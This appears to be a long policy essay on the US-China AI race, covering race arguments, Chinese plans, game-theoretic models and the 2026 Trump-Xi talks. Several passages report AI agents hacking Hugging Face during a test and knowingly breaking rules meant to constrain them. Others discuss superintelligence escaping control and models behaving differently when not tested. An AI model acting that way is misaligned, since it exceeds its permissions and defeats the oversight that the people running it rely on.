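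The fourth version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could give one country a monopoly on power, but conclude that rivals wouldn't let that happen. A country that saw another rushing to build superintelligence would sabotage it, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose a secret American crash programme because it would invite such an attack. They want the United States to prepare to sabotage other countries' projects, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and make more chips at home in case China moves against Taiwan.

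Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI project would work. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues grant, though, that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. AI is also hard to measure, so a government could easily strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat.

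| Version | Prize | What Washington should do | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | The most capable AI first | Build fast with allies | Withhold them |
| Diffusion | The world's customers and standards | Export the whole stack | Sell some (Sacks); deny them (Action Plan) |
| Armed forces | Better forces in the field | Buy, test and deploy faster | Withhold those of military use |
| Deterrence | No monopoly for anyone | Threaten sabotage, avoid a dash | Track them, mainly to stop rogue actors |

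### Does a lead last?

The first premise is strongest when applied to frontier AI. Amadori and colleagues trace how a small lead could become decisive. In their account, AI systems eventually do most AI research, and progress then depends on how good a country's best systems are rather than how many experts it has. The first country to reach that point improves its AI fastest. It uses its systems to design weapons, break into networks and run automated factories, until it can disable a rival's forces with little harm to itself.

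A lead of a few months might matter if AI improves quickly. Suppose one country is six months behind another and capability, by some measure, doubles every year in both. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubled every month, the same six-month lead would make the leader's AI 64 times as capable, and the follower would be far weaker if a war broke out then.

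Critics answer that leads in AI have been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this belief assumes a durable lead, yet the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those percentages come from a leaderboard on which people pick the better of two chatbot answers. Its scale has no natural zero, so a gap of "two per cent" has no clear meaning. The Cipher Brief's piece estimates the gap at two to three months, where people once assumed more than a year, and argues that there is no single threshold in AI after which an advantage becomes permanent.

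Believers in a decisive lead can reply that all this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, while their prediction is about what happens after that. This is a fair reply, but it also means that past evidence can't support their prediction. The last step in their argument, using much better AI to disarm a rival, would be hard even for a country with superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear submarines and mobile missiles even from a superintelligent attacker.

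The diffusion version of the argument rests on much weaker assumptions. Companies that have built their software around one supplier's chips and models don't switch easily, which is enough to give that supplier a lasting commercial advantage. That advantage wouldn't lead to world domination, so a speaker who cites the stakes of the frontier race to argue for export promotion is claiming too much.

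### Is China racing, and how close is it?

The best case for the second premise is that a cautious planner should prepare for what China could do, even without knowing what its leaders want. They have said they want to lead in AI, their companies are months behind American ones, and if their government decided to go all out for superintelligence, it could keep the decision secret.

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear arms race, and that Washington has loosened its own chip controls more than once. The loosened controls are good evidence that American officials don't all believe in the frontier race, but weaker evidence about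 China.

The first two premises are also in tension. If China is only two months behind, the United States is unlikely to get a decisive lead unless progress becomes extremely fast. If China is years behind, there is less need to hurry. Advocates of racing therefore need the gap to stay small enough to justify hurrying but large enough that the lead could be decisive.

Kerry McInerney, another Cambridge scholar, questions why Americans find the premise so plausible. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), she argues that talk of an AI race revives old stereotypes of Asia as a threat to Western civilisation, with the Chinese cast as technically brilliant and morally deficient. This doesn't refute the premise, but it is a reason to ask whether people would accept the same claims about a European rival on the same evidence. According to The Cipher Brief's piece, for instance, Washington treats Chinese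 AI as one state-directed effort when it consists of fiercely competing companies with quite different business models. The stereotype could also hurt the American side. By the same piece's count, China produces about half of the world's AI researchers, and a country that treats them as suspects will recruit fewer of them.

### Does it matter who leads?

Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that even a tie would be dangerous. ArnoldIT's blog post *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his reason: China "could direct more talent, capital, and focus to military applications". With its large industrial base, China might then turn parity in AI into a commanding lead in everything else.

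Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, a CNAS report, makes the broadest case. Drexel, now at the Hudson Institute, thinks the leading country will shape the rules for autonomous weapons, state surveillance, human genetic engineering and the handling of catastrophic risks. These matters call for cooperation between the two powers, but he sees almost no chance of it. He expects near-equality with an uncooperative China to lead both sides to lower their standards, so he wants the largest possible American advantage.

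404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* argues that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one aren't the only options. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner was right to fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they argue that an American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States.

Defenders of the premise usually answer that it only compares the two governments. For all its faults, they say, the United States has elections, courts and a free press, and would be safer with such power than the Chinese Communist Party. Most people in democracies would probably agree about the two governments as they are now. It is harder to say how well elections and courts would restrain a president who controlled superintelligence. Drexel's own evidence also complicates this answer. He finds that democracies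 have no clear idea of how to use AI to strengthen democracy, and that American technology companies abroad often accommodate or even support authoritarian uses, so an American lead in market share could leave other countries no freer.

None of this establishes when the race would end. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says that governments and companies have no clear idea of what "winning" means or what their investments will bring them. Without a defined end, the third premise can justify any amount of effort for any length of time.

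### Can American policy change the order of finish?

Chips are the best reason to think the United States can lead. The most capable models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the Action Plan points out that the United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many of the components and processes needed to make them. Amodei thinks only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips, so he calls the controls the most important influence on whether one side leads or both do.

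Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's success at lower cost strengthened the case for chip export controls, though it had seemed to do the opposite. He argued that developers spend what they save through efficiency on making their models smarter, so a company that uses chips well gains more from each extra one. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can take China falling behind as a sign that the controls work and China catching up as a sign that they are needed even more. Evidence that the controls speed up China's own chipmaking by more than they slow its models would count against them.

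Washington also has to allow for China's response. The Foreign Affairs article describes an escalating cycle of controls and Chinese retaliation, in which each American restriction gives Beijing more reason to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a crisis there could cut off the supply that the United States needs to keep its lead.

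The other way to change the order is to remove rules at home. Abiri challenges a second assumption here, that regulation slows AI companies significantly. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability and attract investment. But much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, where economists have generally found small effects on competitiveness. Safety tests for AI might cost more or less than emission limits did for cars. The Action Plan's recommendations on building permits and electricity are easier to defend on this premise, because a data centre can't train models without power.

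### Is haste cheaper than losing?

Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for the fifth premise. He argued that a country with a "healthy lead" can use some of it for safety, pausing for a few months to get a dangerous system under control, while a country neck and neck with its rival can't risk a pause. Racing early would therefore make the final stage of the race safer. Drexel reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He regards China's poor safety culture as the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and thinks that spreading American systems around the world might do more good than a limited safety agreement.

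Rendall and colleagues answer that racing carries three dangers. The first is that the United States might be overtaken after persuading China that there is a race to win. The second is war. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and both sides may expect to win because neither can measure the other's AI. A country that sees its rival pulling ahead also has a reason to attack while it still can. The third danger, which is new, is that a superintelligent system escapes control, in which case both countries lose. A race makes this more likely because developers in a hurry have less time and money for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended, and they share less of what they learn.

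They also find gaps in the plan for a healthy lead. Aschenbrenner assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States reached superintelligence, that Washington could then frighten or force Beijing into a safety agreement, and that American leaders would choose to use their lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. That is somewhat harsh, since its Action Plan calls for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems and for federal agencies to test frontier models for security risks. But if the American lead is two or three months, it leaves little time for safety work.

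Drexel's case would also be stronger if American laboratories had their own systems under control. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and Rendall and colleagues cite reports of this as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, a lead has no value, because the first country to build AGI would lose control of it.

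Much of this disagreement comes down to how bad it would be to lose. Let an American-led future be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a Chinese-led future some value *L* in between. Suppose that with care the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and that if there is none the United States has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. Haste raises those figures to 15 and 70 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected values are

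care: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*L*) = 0.475 + 0.475*L*

haste: 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3*L*) = 0.595 + 0.255*L*

Haste is better only if *L* is below about 0.55. It therefore makes sense for someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be nearly as bad as extinction, but not for someone who thinks it would be much worse than American leadership yet still more than half as good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials could come to hold the first view. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

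Cooperation could improve the options. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States and China work together on safety research even if they compete on everything else, since whoever finishes first will need to know how to control the resulting AI.

### A two-player example

In that calculation China's behaviour was fixed. In reality each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose that both must choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice, with these illustrative payoffs:

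| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Let *p* be the probability that American officials assign to Chinese restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3.

An official who puts *p* at 0.7 expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, and so chooses restraint. If a report on China's ambitions lowers *p* to 0.6, the expected values become 2.4 and 2.6, and the official races. The report changes the decision without changing anything about China, but only because the official was already close to the threshold. Lowering *p* from 0.95 to 0.85, or from 0.5 to 0.4, would not have changed the decision.

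Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner takes everything. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. The United States should race even if it is certain that China won't, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if neither raced.

A report can therefore push a government towards racing in two ways. It can argue that China is racing, which lowers *p*, or that the winner takes all, which raises the payoff to racing alone. The second argument is more powerful because an official who believes it would favour racing even if China seemed likely to hold back. Only a change in the payoffs could alter that, for example through an agreement with inspections and penalties. The threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is also meant to change the payoffs. If it cut the payoff to racing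 alone from 5 back to 3, restraint would again make sense for a country that trusted its rival enough.

### Safety and information in a race

The two-player game leaves out how carefully the racers build their AI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 journal paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they would hate to see a rival succeed.

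More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and more teams often do too. Surprisingly, information about the teams' skill can also raise the risk. Suppose two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. If both know both skills, the stronger team chooses only as much safety as its lead, because with any more, the weaker team could overtake it by choosing less. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises to 2/3.

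Enmity has an even larger effect. In the same model, if each team values a rival's success half as much as its own, the risk is zero when the teams are ignorant and about 42 per cent when they are informed.

Think tanks that publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI could therefore add to the danger, even when the estimates are accurate. But the result depends on the teams being unable to make a deal. Governments can't enforce a safety agreement without knowing what the other side is doing, so the same information could make restraint possible.

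*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful debate about AI look like a luxury. It can also start a race. In the two-player example, American officials who announce that they mean to win give Chinese officials a reason to expect less American restraint. If the Chinese then speed up, the Americans can cite that as proof that they were right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project for the common good.

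Drexel would reply that this comes too late, since he regards the competition as "unavoidably already underway". If he is right, Chinese officials made up their minds long ago and a change of tone in Washington would achieve little. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's view implies instead that Chinese policy should have responded to what Americans said and did.

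## What China is doing and how it answers American race talk

What Beijing has planned and paid for, and when, helps show whether American rhetoric pushed China into racing. Much of this information is public.

### What the plans ask for

China's 2017 AI plan called for the country to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over a trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). Americans usually quote the last goal as "the world's primary AI innovation center". But Chinese has no articles, and the adjective can mean "major" as well as "primary", so the State Council may have wanted China to be one leading centre among several.

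The next big plan from China's State Council was mostly about using AI. *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), known in English as the AI+ Initiative, sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and "new-generation" smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, so much of the target could be met just by consumers replacing their phones. None of the headline targets concerns the capability of Chinese models.

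Local governments have copied these targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a plan for the city's AI industry, repeats the 90 per cent figure and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry. Xi complained in July 2025 that every province seemed to want the same few industries, including AI and computing power. A government racing to build superintelligence would more likely concentrate its chips in a few places than let dozens of cities build their own data centres.

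China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. After a list of other technologies to encourage, the plan spends half a sentence on exploring "development paths" for general AI. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter in the online forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objects that the Chinese phrase translated as AGI has appeared in such plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" is a better translation.

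Other Chinese publications mostly support the objection. An article in China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper, said the industry had already entered the stage of "general AI", represented by large models. Slides from CCID (2025), a state research institute, use sales figures for large language models to illustrate the state of the "general AI industry". Both used the phrase for products that people could already buy. But the five-year plan calls for exploring paths to general AI, which would be odd if the phrase covered only products already on sale, so its drafters may have meant more than that.

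Readers have formed opposite impressions of the plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the plan help explain the difference. They called for the extraordinary measures in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. A separate passage on AI, quoted in Xinhuanet's *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (2025), called for faster innovation and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* also concludes that Beijing is putting broad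 deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. The plan is still ambitious. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet big on AI in the form of robots and other machines, and warned that an all-in embrace did not guarantee success.

### Money and computing power

China's dedicated state funding for AI is fairly small. A national AI investment fund that began in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The following month Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, more than six times as much, on cloud computing and AI over three years. CCID's slides list America's Stargate data-centre project among foreign programmes at $500 billion over four years, though that figure is planned private spending.

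Chips get far more money, with 344 billion yuan in the third phase of China's chip investment fund, launched in May 2024. Local governments hand out vouchers for computing time, and some have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. The central government has steered new data centres towards the west of the country, where land and power are cheap.

An August 2026 article in China Electronics News (2026) lists a shortage of computing power among the industry's bottlenecks and concedes that China is still catching up in some technologies. It says global competition has moved from model performance to whole industrial ecosystems. *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), from the state telecoms institute CAICT, describes "gigawatt-level" competition in computing infrastructure and growing rivalry over standards. Chinese officials and their advisers clearly think they are competing,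 mostly in what Americans would call the diffusion race.

### The evidence for a race to the frontier

The clearest sign that anyone in China wants AGI comes from the companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said in interviews that AGI is its goal. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, states the same goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its primary objective, and by September he was describing a path to superintelligence. Chief executives in China and the US say such things partly to attract staff and capital. Liang is easier to believe than most because his own hedge fund paid for DeepSeek in its early years, so he had no outside investors to impress.

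The armed forces are buying AI too. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. CSET researchers collected nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the People's Liberation Army, covering 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners included private companies and universities as well as the big state arms makers. This is good evidence of a race to equip armed forces, but we can infer little from it about a race to build frontier AI, because an army can buy drones and targeting software even if its government isn't pursuing superintelligence.

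State support for the model developers is also ambiguous evidence of Beijing's aims. We would expect cheap computing, patient state shareholders and tolerance of heavy losses if Beijing wanted to reach AGI first, but it gave similar support to makers of solar panels and electric cars.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the Chinese race to superintelligence largely an American construction. His argument depends on this gap between what companies say and what the state does. He wrote the paper before the 15th Five-Year Plan came out, but the plan has only half a sentence on general AI, which does little to prove him wrong.

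Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, disagrees. He told a briefing in May 2026 that the Chinese government's "number-one priority is catching up to the United States in AI", as quoted in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that China aims to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) calls that judgement "hysterical". Both American claims could be true without China being in a frontier race, because a government can want to catch up or have influence without believing that the first to build superintelligence takes everything.

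The claim that China will race soon is harder to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues write only that China does not "yet" appear intent on building superintelligence. Chinese leaders might change their minds within months if AI systems began doing most AI research, and published plans would give little warning. China already has the companies and engineers it would need, along with a great many state-backed data centres.

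Brookings gives two reasons why Chinese developers run different races from American ones: constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus. If developers make small, cheap models because they can't get enough chips, they will probably join the frontier race once they have enough. If they do it because officials and customers want useful products, more chips would mostly bring more products. Liang pointed to the constraint in 2024, when he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

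### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. It counts the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it reported that this lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to fourteen.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so this is also a rough estimate of the American lead over China, though it leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones. After the September summit, Trump claimed a longer lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as quoted by CBS News, but he didn't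 say what he was measuring.

A company can match a score seven months late more easily if it can study the leader's product or train on its answers, which is called distillation. The lag therefore doesn't show what Chinese developers could do with nobody to follow. Release dates also understate the American lead when American companies don't release their best models. Benchmark scores don't measure how many people a country's chips can serve, which matters more for the diffusion race.

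The gap can be smaller for a single skill. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Tech Times reported that Amodei guessed Chinese developers would need six to twelve months to match it. About five months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. A congressional report repeated that comparison in one of its most alarming passages.

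### The House investigation of Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a joint investigation they had begun in April. They obtained documents and briefings from three companies that use AI models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

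The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are in wide use across the American economy. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and because no American open-weight model competes at the price. The committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation, saying that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. They described free distribution as a state strategy to make other countries dependent. They also reported that developers had begun asking some large users to negotiate separate agreements. They warned that the models' cyber abilities are growing and that their behaviour may differ in ways ordinary tests don't detect.

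The most convincing finding is about why companies choose Chinese models. The investigators asked companies that had chosen them, and the answer was unwelcome to American developers.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees say that much of the use is hard to track. Some of the evidence is in a classified annex. The American developers the committees consulted compete with the Chinese models, and one of them supplied the comparison with Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't sell models, made the weaker claim that Zhipu's was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It is hard to see what result would count against the warning about behaviour that tests may not detect.

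The evidence that Beijing has a strategy of creating lasting dependence is mixed. The State Council called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", but the language about dependence comes from researchers at a state academy. Their writing is weak evidence of government strategy, since American think tanks also recommend many things that no president has adopted.

The chairmen also write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their example implies a lead of five months, which may be too short for hospitals and banks to fix their software but is only a month shorter than the assumed lead. The report is mainly evidence that China is doing well in the diffusion race, including inside the United States. None of its five findings is about a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence first.

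### DeepSeek R1 and what people made of it

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips, though many people took it for the whole cost.

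On 27 January investors cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion because they thought efficient models would need fewer chips. Brown recounts in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and the Australian government judged it a threat to national security. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated DeepSeek's "arrival out of nowhere".

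Chinese leaders had noticed DeepSeek before R1 caused alarm in the United States. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and another with Xi in February.

Liu and Widder compared how four groups talked about DeepSeek in the months after the release: the US government, the state news site Xinhuanet, and users of Reddit and of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They organised the comparison around sovereignty, scale and openness. DeepSeek had trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls on sales to China. American officials saw the chip as a gap in the controls, while Xinhuanet's writers saw it as evidence that a blockade had failed. Users of the two forums were less interested in which country was winning. People on Reddit mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, while engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek and then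 pointed out that it still relied on Nvidia's software.

Liu and Widder argue more broadly that people use talk of a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite the results as proof of the race, which starts the cycle again. Their best example is the H800. Export controls led to a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and members of Congress used that success to argue for more controls. They see the same cycle in the pursuit of scale. Investors and governments who believe that capability comes from ever more computing power pay for data centres, which then look like evidence for the belief. When R1 appeared to need much less computing power, American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres faster.

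The loop is plausible, and it explains why R1 changed so few minds. But comparing texts can only show how people argued. Officials who already wanted tighter controls would probably have found another reason for them without R1. In the H800 example, the controls explain most of what happened, and talk of a race matters only if it helped bring them about.

### Does American talk make China race?

The timing counts against the simplest version of the self-fulfilling claim. The State Council published its plan in July 2017, four months before Schmidt's speech. If anything foreign prompted the plan, more likely causes are the Obama White House's AI reports of October 2016 and the defeats of the best Go players in 2016 and 2017 by AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. The White House reports were mainly about research, regulation and jobs, not about beating China.

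Chinese reactions to the chip controls are much easier to find. After October 2022, Beijing put its largest sum yet into the chip fund, restricted exports of gallium and germanium (two metals used in chipmaking), and pushed state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under licence. He explained in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry. These efforts are not purely a reaction to the controls. The first chip fund dates from 2014, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' views on the five-year plan, notes that China's official high-tech ambitions go back decades. The controls probably made an old policy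 more urgent and much better funded.

The best case of American words changing a Chinese decision is a small one. In July 2025, just after the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip. American policy had become looser while the talk was harsh, so here, unusually, one can tell the two apart. The account relies on unnamed sources, though, and the regulators had other motives, including security worries and a wish to help Huawei. The result was also that China bought fewer American chips, which is an odd way to speed up. (The House committees' announcement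 of their report was House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), so each side has now accused the other of the same plan.)

China's 15th Five-Year Plan gives general AI half a sentence, though the plan was a likely place for a change to appear if American race talk alone could alter Beijing's course. In the year and a half before the legislature passed it, a US congressional commission had called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and the White House had named its AI plan "Winning the Race". Chinese researchers were paying attention, as CCID included Stargate in its slides within three months of the project's announcement. Beijing could have made a larger decision in secret, or officials may have discounted the rhetoric because Washington kept approving chip sales.

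In public, China has answered race talk by denying that it wants a race. People's Daily Online accuses Americans of "threat inflation" that serves domestic industry and could hinder technical dialogue about risk. An editorial in the Beijing Cultural Review, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasts America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's supposedly human-centred approach. Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025 that a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. China is also competing this way for other countries' goodwill and business. However, state media's messages to foreigners are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders say to one another, and Chinese archives are even less likely than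 American ones to reveal those conversations soon.

There is good evidence that American chip controls changed Chinese policy, but very little that American rhetoric did so by itself. This fits the two-player example, because a chip ban costs American companies money and so gives Chinese officials better evidence of American intentions than an essay does. The rhetoric could still have had a large indirect effect if it helped produce the controls.

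### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. They agreed on nothing specific in Beijing in May. Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and when asked which ones, he cited those "that we talk about all the time". Bessent said the United States could have such talks "because we are in the lead". McGuire expected little from the talks. He said that in the Biden administration's dialogue with China, the Americans had sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls.

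The September summit in Washington produced more. Officials had exchanged views on AI during trade consultations shortly beforehand, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both, but on the new American term "super intelligence" it said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Less than a day after Xi returned home, Trump ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

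Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. Afterwards he announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes Trump speaking of "joint guardrails" and saying, at the same press conference, that "whoever wins SI wins."

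According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Bessent's version covers far more, but without a text it is unclear which actions count as major.

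The document most likely to have influenced these talks is a technical assessment of the model Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic published in early April, five weeks before the Beijing summit. Tech Times calls the model the immediate catalyst for putting AI safety on the agenda, and White House officials mentioned models of this kind to reporters. But the officials were presumably worried about the model itself, and a private briefing about the same software flaws might have had the same effect. In that case, publishing the assessment made no difference. The assessment also described a dangerous capability and did not argue for racing.

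Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fears of catastrophe moved AI to the top of September's agenda. By then officials had plenty of reasons for such fears, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Any essay or open letter from the summer came too late to start the talks, though it may have helped to keep them going. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, which is almost the same wording as in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

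No official appears to have credited a report or letter with any of these results. Neither president had to give up much or stop building anything, so neither needed much persuading.

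## Commission reports and what Congress and the White House did with them

The path from report to decision is easiest to trace for commissions, because almost every step leaves a dated public document. Commissions can also claim the most influence. By its own count, the NSCAI got at least 19 recommendations into a single act of Congress.

### How a recommendation becomes law

Congress creates a commission by passing a law that sets its subject, its deadline and how its members are chosen. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, lists 174 commissions created since 1989. In most cases Congress can ignore a commission's report without replying, but for military base closures it bound itself in advance to deal quickly with the commission's list.

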